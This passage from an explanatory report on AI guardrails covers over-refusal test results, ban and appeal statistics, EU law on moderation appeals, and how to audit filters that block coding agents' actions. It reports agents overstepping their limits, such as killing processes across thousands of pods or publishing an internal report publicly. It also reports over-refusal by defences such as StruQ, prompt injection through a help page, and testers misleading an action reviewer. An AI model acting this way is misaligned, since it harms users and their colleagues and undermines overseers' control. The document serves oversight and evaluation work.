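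The right repair for this filter is more training data, with correctly labelled sets like the four questions above. Even that can fail in a way that is easy to overlook. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes StruQ and SecAlign, two defences against prompt injection that train the main model instead of adding a separate filter. StruQ refused about 70% of harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" or "override", including documentation on how "to ignore whitespace differences" when comparing files. A guard could also learn to reject harmless texts that contain such words.

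SecAlign's training data had included harmless security documents labelled as safe. The model refused only 3.3% to 6.7% of harmless texts that used the trigger words in ordinary contexts, but 45% to 65% of those that also contained security vocabulary. For example, it followed instructions to override a timeout setting but refused guidance on bypassing certificate checks in a test environment. It had apparently learned to react to a combination of words instead of a single word. A developer who tested only ordinary contexts would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The Python team should therefore keep some pairs out of training for testing, including some from other settings, such as a system administrator killing a process on a hospital's server.

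If the filter is following its policy, new examples won't help unless someone first changes the policy. In August 2026, Anthropic described repairing the Fable 5 biology classifier this way. It rewrote the classifier's rules to set out harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The repair cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic deliberately kept virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked, so a virologist who reports a false positive in that field is objecting to the policy.

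After any change, developers have to retest the filter on harmful texts, because a filter that stopped working would also produce fewer false positives. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The announcement doesn't include the rate of missed requests before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, the company gave up for the 85%.

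### What over-refusal tests can diagnose

Over-refusal test sets are ready-made collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest also includes harmful prompts for contrast. PHTest, the set with the question about killing a mosquito, contains only harmless ones. Lek and colleagues ran a range of guards on both, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Guard | Harmless PHTest prompts accepted | F1 on XSTest | Average F1 on six test sets |
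|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98.0% | 41.2 | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94.8% | 88.4 | 78.1 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 87.9% | 88.8 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.2% | 90.8 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.0% | 94.6 | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.9% | 79.9 | 70.1 |

ShieldGemma has the best result on PHTest and by far the worst average F1, because it flags few prompts of any kind. But its AUPRC on XSTest, which measures performance across all thresholds, is 82.5, so it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well. The 0.5 threshold is too high for it. Its developers could probably improve it more by lowering the threshold than by collecting new data.

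WildGuard has the best score on XSTest but accepts fewer PHTest prompts than any other guard in the table except Granite Guardian. A good result on one over-refusal set therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another. One possible reason is that XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers have had years to learn its patterns. Even the best guard that Piano and colleagues trained to mark harmless expressions rejected 17% of the prompts in OR-Bench-hard, another demanding set.

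Test sets also contain a far higher share of harmful prompts than ordinary traffic does, which can make a filter look more precise than it will be in use. Islam and colleagues report that LR-Guard wrongly flags fewer safe XSTest prompts than ARBITER. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, LR-Guard missed 3.3% of the harmful prompts and flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. About 99% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, but the set has roughly ten harmful prompts for every harmless one, judging by the reported rates.

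If only 1% of a service's prompts were harmful and the same error rates applied, the guard would correctly flag 97 of 10,000 prompts and wrongly flag 896, so about nine in ten blocks would be mistakes. The real share of mistakes would probably be lower, because most everyday prompts are easier to classify than those in WildJailbreak. Still, a developer reading a log of blocks should expect false positives to be common, even with an accurate guard.

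### When a filter misses an attack

A guard normally highlights nothing in a harmful text that it allows. But authorized testers know the text is harmful and can investigate why its score stayed low. Leave-one-out still works if they keep track of the sign of each word's credit, which is positive if the word raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

Testers can also score the harmful passage alone. If a test message scores 0.30 and its harmful passage alone scores 0.25, the filter doesn't recognize this kind of harm, and the developers need new examples or a new category. If the passage alone scores 0.85, the filter does recognize it, but something in the rest of the message lowers the score. The cause could be the content of the surrounding text or just its length, since Lek and colleagues found that several guards miss decisive words near the start of a long prompt. Testers can find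 out which by replacing the surrounding text with neutral text of the same length.

In a conversation, the testers also need to know which message carried the intent. They can find out with the replacement test that Subramanian and colleagues used to label their training data. In the fake bank email example, replacing the second message lowered the outcome's harm score from 0.85 to 0.35. Suppose the same replacement lowers the guard's own score only from 0.42 to 0.41. A message that was essential to the fraud then had almost no effect on the guard's score. Training on more examples of suspicious final messages wouldn't fix this, because the guard has to learn how the messages work together.

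Counting misses by category shows which kinds of harm a filter doesn't cover, such as the financial wrongdoing on which Azure's filter scored zero. Testers have to record which safeguard stopped each attack, or one safeguard may hide gaps in another. Anthropic's launch announcement says an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of the single-message requests. But Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, so this result doesn't show that the classifiers caught every request. If the model declined some that the classifiers had missed, that gap would become apparent only when a later model was more willing to help.

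Some misses matter much less than others. Anthropic judged that the bypass Amazon's researchers reported in June had exposed only routine defensive security work. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit the report demonstrated. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Attribution is most useful for judging how many kinds of task are affected. If a miss depends on one unfamiliar term, testers can check whether the filter handles other requests of the same kind. If the filter scores a whole class of requests low whatever their wording, the gap is broader and more urgent.

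A fix for one attack can create new false positives, as Anthropic's did after the Amazon report. If a fix blocked harmless debugging requests like the Python question, the developers would have to start again with the pairs they had kept out of training.

### Do highlights help people find faults?

Everything so far depends on developers drawing the right conclusion from an explanation, and there is some evidence from outside guardrails that they do. In the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's highlights, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

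The experiment had no control group, so part of the change may have come from looking at the pictures a second time. The fault was also unusually easy to see, because highlighted snow is obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. In a text filter, a highlighted "kill" looks like a good reason for a block until someone reads the rest of the sentence.

Evidence about guardrails is more indirect. Lek and colleagues suggest that highlights would be useful when a user reports a wrong refusal, but they tested their highlights by rewriting prompts and having another guard judge the results. Testing the benefit to developers would require guards with known faults, such as one that reacts to the word "kill", one with a badly set threshold and one with a mistaken rule. Some developers would get the guard's highlights, some highlights on random words, and others only scores. Researchers would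 count how many in each group identified the fault. The group with random highlights is important because any marking might make people read more carefully. It would also show how often a wrong highlight leads developers to the wrong repair.

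## What does a blocked user need in order to appeal?

To contest the block on the Python question, the programmer has to know that a filter blocked it, which rule the filter applied, and to which text. Someone with the power to reverse the decision must then read the appeal. If a hidden safeguard makes a user's answers worse, as Anthropic first planned for some users of Fable 5, the user doesn't know there is anything to appeal. A person using another company's app may not know either, because the guardrail returns the category to the app's developer, who may show only an error message.

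The programmer may not need to know which words raised the score. A user appeals by arguing that the rule doesn't cover the text, which is a question of policy correctness that a reviewer can answer by reading both. "The violence rule is about hurting people, and I was ending a program" is a good argument even if the filter reacted to "won't stop". Faithful highlights matter more to the developers who have to prevent the next mistake. Users need them mainly when the trigger may be in text they never saw, like the tool name that may have caused the classifier to react when a scientist typed "hello!".

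### A blocked request and a banned account

Companies have appeal procedures for banned accounts, but often nothing comparable for a single blocked request. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the enforcement actions the company may take: restricting accounts, sending warnings, preventing users from sharing content, removing search results, hiding GPTs (user-customized versions of ChatGPT) and moderating its forums. The list doesn't include blocking a prompt. A user could still try to appeal, since OpenAI invites appeals against any enforcement action based on "your content or activity". OpenAI says it "may" notify users of its reasons and "may" reassess a decision.

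A formal appeal would also be slow. The programmer wants to end the process now and can replace "kill" with "end" in a few seconds. A reversal next week would help only if the developers also changed the filter. For one harmless question, a button that sends the text to a slower guard or another model would be more useful than a formal appeal.

A wrong block can matter later if it stays on the user's record. In its report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's policy violations and sends warnings, and said that users could lose access to a service or their whole account for repeated misuse. Human reviewers typically confirmed the individual violations that could lead to termination, so a mistaken block wouldn't necessarily count toward it. However, OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to circumvent safety filters as another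 reason for warnings. Someone who rewords a harmless question five times to get past a mistaken block can appear to be making such an attempt. If a reviewer finds that the original block was wrong, the company should therefore also correct the account's history.

OpenAI lets users appeal warnings and deactivations, normally through a link in the email announcing them. On its help page about deactivated accounts, OpenAI gives broad reasons such as "Violence and self-harm" and asks users for any relevant context. A user who has hundreds of conversations and doesn't know which one caused the problem would have to guess which one to explain. A wrong guess matters more if the company will consider only one appeal.

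### What Anthropic's appeal figures can show

Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals every six months. For July to December 2025, Anthropic (2026) reports 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, a rate of 3.3%. For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, or about 10.6%. Earlier figures from Anthropic (2025) for late 2024 and Anthropic (2025) for early 2025 complete two years:

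| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Some appeals concern bans from an earlier period, so the last two columns are approximate.

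Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each grew almost eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason. It may have banned more people by mistake, made its reviewers more lenient, or received more convincing appeals. The totals also cover much more than guardrail errors. Anthropic can ban people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier misread a conversation.

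The share of appeals that succeed depends partly on how many rightly banned people appeal, so it doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong. Suppose two companies each ban 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and at each company 50 of the wrongly banned people appeal and win. At the first company, 50 of the 900 rightly banned people also appeal and lose, so half of all appeals succeed. At the second, 450 of them appeal and lose, so only 10% of appeals succeed.

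The range of possible error rates is wide. If the 42,000 reversed bans were the only mistakes in the first half of 2026, about 0.4% of Anthropic's bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, the figure would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. Neither assumption is very plausible. Some wrongly banned people give up or never see the notice, but people who think they have a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Reviewers also make mistakes, and they may restore a correctly banned account as a second chance.

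Better explanations could raise the reversal rate. If a notice clearly explained why a user was banned, fewer rightly banned people might appeal, and wrongly banned people could argue their cases better. A larger share of appeals would then succeed even if Anthropic made no more mistakes. To estimate how many bans are wrong, it would have to review a random sample that includes bans nobody appealed. It could mix the banned accounts with accounts it had not banned, so that reviewers did not know the original decision.

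OpenAI's equivalent figures are harder to find. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 and counts of government requests for data, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The company reports on complaints in data files that accompany its annual report under EU law, but those files cover only the EU. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company records warnings under the heading for suspensions of service and counts two actions against the same content separately. Dividing reversals by "suspensions" would therefore not give a rate comparable to Anthropic's.

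### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of some online services a right to reasons and to an appeal, depending on the type of service (Council of the EU, 2022). A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes this information available to the public at the user's request. An online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites.

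| Provision | Services it binds | What users get |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | all intermediary services, including hosting services | published rules on moderation, including automated decisions |
| Article 17 | hosting services, including platforms | a statement of reasons |
| Article 20 | online platforms | an internal complaint system |
| Article 21 | online platforms | access to an independent dispute body |

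Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21 unless their platforms are very large.

Article 17 applies when a provider removes or demotes content, stops payments, suspends all or part of the service, or closes an account because the user's information is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. The provider must tell the user which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or contract term it applied, why the information violates it, and how to contest the decision. The explanation must be as specific as reasonably possible, and specific enough for the user to appeal.

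A category such as "violence" would identify the rule but not explain why the Python question breaks it. A rationale could explain that. Article 17 doesn't require highlighted words, though in a long conversation it may be hard to give the facts without pointing to a passage.

The article may even require some faithfulness, because the notice must include "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision". If the filter reacted to "kill" and the notice described an attempt to sabotage someone's computer, the notice would arguably misstate what the provider relied on. The provider might reply that it relied on the filter's whole verdict rather than on any particular word. The article's text doesn't settle which reading is right.

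Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it must give reasons for the outcome. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions. Platforms may not make them solely by automated means, so running the same text through the same filter again would not be enough.

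Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified body that is independent of the platform. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases, and users pay nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. But the body's decisions aren't binding, so a platform can refuse to restore an account even after losing, though the user can still go to court.

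### Does the law reach a blocked chatbot prompt?

Probably none of these appeal rights cover a prompt that a guardrail blocks in a private chat. Article 17 applies only if the chatbot is a hosting service. A chatbot that saves conversations stores information that users provide, so it may at least partly fit the definition.

The block must also be one of the restrictions in the article. Blocking the Python question did not hide it from other people, since nobody else could see it. If a filter stops the chatbot's answer, the withheld text comes from the model, but the article is about information from the user. The closest match is suspending the service "in part", which could conceivably include refusing one answer but better fits the loss of a whole feature.

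Articles 20 and 21 fit even less well, because they apply only to online platforms, which make users' information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. A private chat doesn't do this, unlike a public forum or a store where users publish their own GPTs. Someone whose GPT OpenAI removes from the store therefore has a much stronger claim than the programmer.

ChatGPT's new legal status doesn't change this. In its press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a status that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports that ChatGPT search averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the six months to 30 September. By January 2027, OpenAI must begin to meet extra duties, such as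 assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights.

These extra duties don't include the appeal rights in Articles 20 and 21, which apply only to online platforms. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms on the same day, so a Reddit user can contest a removed post under both articles. The search engine designation doesn't give ChatGPT users the same right when a prompt is blocked.

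*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the chat interface doesn't always search the web, and leaves open whether the Commission will ever designate it separately. It says there is a case for including the chat function in OpenAI's risk assessment as a "related system". The assessment might then examine whether the chat function's filters block too much lawful speech. That could improve the filters for everyone, but it wouldn't give the programmer a decision on the Python question.

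The companies' own reports differ on which services the law covers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that Anthropic considers within the law's scope, and it lists prompt classifiers among the protections that apply to parts outside that scope. In its cover letter, OpenAI includes the chat interface among the services it reports on and says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but it doesn't specify which ones. These are the companies' interpretations of the law, and a regulator or court might interpret it differently.

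Account bans fit the law more easily because Article 17 explicitly mentions closing an account, but the ban must still result from information the user provided. A ban for writing threats would meet that condition if the chatbot counts as a hosting service, but a ban for using the chatbot from an unsupported country probably would not.

### When the reviewer can't see the text

Social media disputes show how an appeal can fail even where the law clearly applies. Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026) is a dispute body certified under Article 21 that hears cases about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. RTÉ reports that from April 2025 to March 2026 the centre received 24,000 disputes, of which more than 12,000 were within its remit, and decided more than 10,000.

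In most of these cases, the centre apparently never judged the content. According to Courthouse News, it issued more than 7,000 default decisions in the user's favour because platforms had not supplied the evidence it needed. It had enough evidence to fully assess fewer than 150 account suspensions. A user who wins by default still doesn't know whether the suspension was justified, and the platform doesn't have to accept the result.

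Default decisions also make success rates misleading. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. If that 52% includes default decisions, some of the difference may reflect missing evidence rather than stricter review. These rates can't be used to judge whether Anthropic's 10.6% is high or low, because most social media disputes concern public posts, while a ban on a chatbot account can depend on months of private conversations.

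Missing evidence would be an even bigger problem in a dispute over a guardrail. A user can give an outside reviewer a copy of a conversation, but usually not the system prompt, the tool descriptions or the version of the filter that made the decision. In the "hello!" case, the reviewer would see a greeting and could easily conclude that the classifier was wrong. But the reviewer couldn't tell from the user's copy whether the classifier had misapplied a rule to a connected tool or had malfunctioned. The company would have to save the full input at the time of the block, because it may have changed the tools and the system prompt by the time anyone reads the appeal.

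### Do explanations help reviewers?

Explanations can speed up a review if they are specific. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese et al., 2024) tested this with professional social media moderators. Generic explanations made no difference to their speed, and the moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations, which tied parts of the post to the policy it broke, reduced the time per decision by 7.4%.

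That saving is modest but could free up many hours of reviewers' time. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took five minutes to review, a figure chosen only for illustration, reviewers would need about 183 hours a day, and a 7.4% saving would free up about 14 of them. Most banned users would presumably want the company to spend those hours on the hard cases.

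Faster decisions are useful only if they are at least as accurate. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school test questions with help from an AI model. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. A rationale that reads well but doesn't reflect why the guardrail blocked the text could sway reviewers in the same way.

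A company can reduce this risk by having reviewers read the policy and the text, record a first judgment, and only then open the filter's explanation. The explanation would then save reviewers less time, since they could no longer start at the highlighted words. For very long conversations, the company could compromise by pointing reviewers to the relevant messages without showing the category or rationale.

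### Do explanations help users?

The evidence on users also comes mostly from social media. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation when moderators removed a post were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for automated notices. But the study was not randomized, and moderators may have explained removals more often to people who were likely to follow the rules anyway.

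In a companion survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver and colleagues questioned 907 Reddit users whose posts had just been removed, and 37% did not understand why. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. Feeling fairly treated is valuable, but it doesn't help users overturn a mistake, and a plausible but false explanation might even lead a wrongly blocked user to accept the decision.

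Offering an appeal may not make people feel better treated. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several kinds of appeal against automated moderation in an online experiment. None of them improved people's sense of fairness, accountability, trustworthiness or control compared with having no appeal. Participants used their appeals to dispute the particular decision, but also to object to automated moderation and its inconsistency. A reviewer who can only check whether the filter applied a rule correctly cannot address those broader objections.

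The people in all of these studies could usually see the post in question and knew roughly who might object to it. A chatbot user may have a much longer text to search and no audience to consider, so explanations could matter more. Reddit users also had fewer posts removed after an explanation, but a similar drop in blocks by a guardrail could mean either that users had learned the rules or that they had learned how to avoid detection.

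### How much should a company disclose?

Detailed feedback helps harmless users rephrase a request, but it can also help someone with a harmful request do the same. Faithful highlights increase this risk because they show what the filter responds to. Unfaithful highlights reveal less about the filter, but they may mislead a wrongly blocked user about which text caused the block.

Even with only the verdict, users can learn something about what the guardrail blocks by rewording a request and trying again. Withholding the details slows this down and gives the company more chances to notice a suspicious series of attempts. How much this helps depends on the harm at stake. Telling the programmer that "kill" caused the block would reveal little that people couldn't guess. In a field such as biological weapons, where a single success could be disastrous, a company has a good reason to give even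 harmless users less detail.

It doesn't have to choose one level of detail for everyone:

| What the company discloses | Who receives it | Benefit for an appeal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| category and text of the rule | every blocked user | enough to dispute a short request | may not identify the problem in a long conversation |
| marked spans | verified users | can locate a trigger, including text the user didn't write | a verified user can still misuse them |
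| full input, scores, threshold, filter version and rationale | reviewers | allows a full check and a rerun | exposes private conversations to more people |

A category such as the one in Anthropic's stop_details field is the safest option, but it can be too vague for a user to contest. Adding the text of the rule would help at little extra risk if the policy is already public. The company could also name the part of the input that the decision concerned, such as "your third message" or "a connected tool", without marking individual words. That would be enough for most appeals and less useful for evading the filter than marking words. It might also be more accurate, since selecting words added little to MTAG-Probe's selection of messages.

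Showing spans to verified users makes most sense for businesses that send many requests and need to find the cause of repeated blocks. OpenAI already requires some users to verify their identity or age. But verification doesn't show what someone intends, and criminals can take over a verified account. Requiring it also leaves out people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those asking about their own health. They would still need a way to appeal that doesn't depend on seeing the spans.

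Reviewers need the full record because they may have to test the filter's explanation by changing the text and running the filter again, as a developer would. They can then send the user a short decision without the scores or test results.

A useful first notice to the programmer could be short: "An automated filter blocked your last message under our violence rule, which covers threats and instructions for hurting people. It also checked the error log you attached. You can ask a person to review this decision." The programmer would then know which rule to dispute and which text to discuss, even without a score or a highlighted word.

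A virologist whose question was blocked as part of a safety margin needs a different notice. It should say that the company deliberately blocks some harmless requests in this field, and describe how to apply for an exemption if there is one. Otherwise the virologist may spend the whole appeal trying to prove that the question was harmless, which the company may never have doubted.

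## What can an overseer learn from records of blocked model behaviour?

Suppose the programmer asks an AI agent that can run commands to deal with the stuck Python process. The agent proposes "pkill python", which would end every Python program running under an account the programmer shares with two colleagues. A guardrail correctly blocks the command, so nobody appeals. An overseer would still want to know why the agent chose such a drastic command and how many similar ones the guardrail let through.

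Real agents do this on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two sessions in which Anthropic's filter stopped Claude's actions. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the other, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

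### Filters that block an agent's actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the filter as a classifier, run on another Claude model, that checks actions that could do real damage, such as commands to the operating system. The first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage takes the same input, writes out its reasoning and decides whether to block. The agent receives the reason for a block and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.

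| Anthropic's test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, out of 52 real ones that went beyond the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% amounts to about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. For instance, one user's request to clean up a proposed code change did not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

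OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. A separate reviewing agent approves or denies each request to act outside the sandbox and gives a reason. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

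In synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those that resulted from prompt injection. The second figure covers only three kinds of attack. Across all the kinds Trębacz and colleagues tested, including destructive deletions, it drops to 90.2%, although they consider most of the additional missed actions not serious enough to block. They have no set of real cases like Anthropic's 52, on which Anthropic's filter did much worse than on synthetic ones.

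### What a record has to contain

To recheck the verdict on "pkill python", an outsider would need roughly the following:

| Item | Example | Use to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Action and full context | the command, the conversation, the pages the agent read, who shares the account | judge whether the action was harmful and what led to it |
| Filter's input | the user's messages and the agent's commands | run the filter again on the same text |
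| Versions | the filter's version and the full text of the policy | distinguish a change in the filter from a change in the agent |
| Score and threshold | 0.81 and 0.50 | find near misses |
| Category and span | "affects others", "pkill python" | sort the blocks and find the relevant step |
| Rationale | "The user asked to stop one process, and this would stop all of them." | compare the stated reason with the policy |
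| What happened next | the agent listed the processes and ended only the stuck one | tell a safer alternative from a workaround |

A verdict can depend on facts that may change before an audit. Anthropic's filter now checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, because sending the same code to one place can be routine and to another a leak. If the log doesn't record the result of that check and the owner later makes a private destination public, a correct decision to allow the upload will look like a miss.

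An auditor also needs the policy's text, not just its name, because the text can differ between users. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that companies can replace part of the reviewer's policy and individual users can set their own, so an auditor who read only OpenAI's default policy could misjudge many verdicts.

A log should also show how the filter reached its decision. According to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), OpenAI's reviewer rates each action's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It always denies critical actions, and it allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorized them and no rule forbids them. An entry that reads "high risk, denied" would not show whether the user's authorization was insufficient or a rule forbade the action. OpenAI also distinguishes denials from timeouts, in which the reviewer doesn't answer in time. If a log combined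 the two, server delays could be mistaken for an increase in dangerous behaviour.

An agent pursuing one goal can be blocked several times. Anthropic's filter lets an agent try again after a block, up to three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Codex, a user can approve a denied action for one retry, and the reviewer may deny it again. Overseers should therefore count episodes as well as blocks, so that they don't mistake one agent's repeated attempts for the work of several dangerous agents.

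Some overseers will want to rerun the agent as well as the filter, for example to see whether the agent would still propose "pkill python" if it had not read a particular page. They will need the model's exact settings. When Subramanian and colleagues replayed conversations, they had to use a configuration that prevented the hardware's grouping of requests from affecting the output. Otherwise, an overseer could mistake random variation for an effect of the page.

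### Causes outside the blocked action

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous. In the example, the agent might have been overeager and used more force than the programmer wanted. It might have made an honest mistake by assuming that nobody else used the account. A help page might have contained a hidden instruction to stop every Python program, including a security monitor. Or the agent might have been misaligned, meaning it was pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see this kind of misalignment in practice.

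The filter should block the command in all four cases, and it could assign the same category and mark the same words each time. But the first two cases call for better training, the third for better protection against injected text, and the fourth for a much wider investigation. To tell the cases apart, an overseer has to read what the agent had read before it acted.

The filter may never have received that material. Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's own messages from the classifier's input, because a web page could contain an attack and the agent could argue persuasively for a bad action. Including them also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Without them, however, the classifier can't trace where details came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up that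 ID or invented it.

A rationale from this classifier could accurately state that the programmer never authorized ending every process, but it couldn't mention the help page. Highlights from MTAG-Probe would also leave out the page, because they can mark only the user's words. The record therefore needs to include both the filter's input, so that an overseer can recheck the verdict, and the agent's full input, so that they can find the cause.

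OpenAI's reviewer receives tool outputs and the messages that the agent showed the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Its rationale could cite the help page, but text on the page could also influence the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

Agents that delegate work create another gap. The main agent's instruction to a helper agent appears in the helper's record where a user's message would normally be, so even a task the user never wanted looks fully authorized. Anthropic's filter checks the task when the main agent hands it over. An overseer also needs the main agent's record to judge the helper's actions.

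A record can contain an attack even if the agent did nothing wrong. Feng and colleagues designed AdaGuard to judge the agent's behaviour, so a malicious request or an injected instruction does not count as a violation by itself. An auditor who counted every injected instruction as a failure would blame agents for attacks they had ignored.

### Estimating what the filter missed

Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000,000 actions in a month and the guardrail blocks 2,000 of them. An auditor draws random samples of the blocked and the allowed actions, and reviewers judge each one against the policy:

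| | Total | Sampled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 2,000 | 200 | 40 | 400 |
| Allowed | 998,000 | 1,000 | 2 | about 2,000 |

The share of harmful actions that the guardrail caught is then

400 / (400 + 2,000) ≈ 0.17

or about one sixth.

Two harmful actions are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the number of misses runs from roughly 240 to 7,200, so even if the 400 is exactly right, the guardrail may have caught anywhere from 5% to 62% of the harmful actions. If the auditor had found no harmful actions among the 1,000, up to about 3,000 misses would still have been plausible. If the auditor sampled 10,000 allowed actions and found 20 harmful ones, the interval would narrow to about 1,200 to 3,100 misses, and the share caught to between 11% and 25%.

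The records of the 2,000 blocks don't show how many harmful actions the guardrail missed. Even if every block came with a perfectly faithful explanation, those explanations would be the same whether the guardrail had missed 240 harmful actions or 7,200.

The number of blocks is also a poor guide to how the agents behaved, because 1,600 of the blocks stopped harmless actions. The total is close to the estimated 2,400 harmful actions only by coincidence.

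The estimates depend heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. If reviewers wrongly labelled one more allowed action harmful, the estimate would rise by about 1,000 misses, so a second person should check every allowed action they label harmful. If they recognized only half of the harmful actions in the sample of allowed actions, the true number of misses would be closer to 4,000.

Human reviewers can miss most dangerous actions. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine approval requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual, and an auditor has more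 time for each decision. Still, an audit of 1,200 actions should include some known dangerous ones to measure how many the reviewers overlook.

The experiment also suggests that a user's approval is weak evidence that an action was harmless. Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see. An auditor who treated every approved action as safe would be testing the filter against the decisions of people who often don't read the command.

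Overseers can also measure misses by planting attacks, which doesn't depend on finding rare events. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real records of coding sessions and tested Anthropic's filter on them. After Anthropic strengthened the filter, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. A filter could catch 93% of planted attacks and still miss five sixths of the harm in ordinary use if overeager agents caused most of that harm.

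### Choosing which actions to sample

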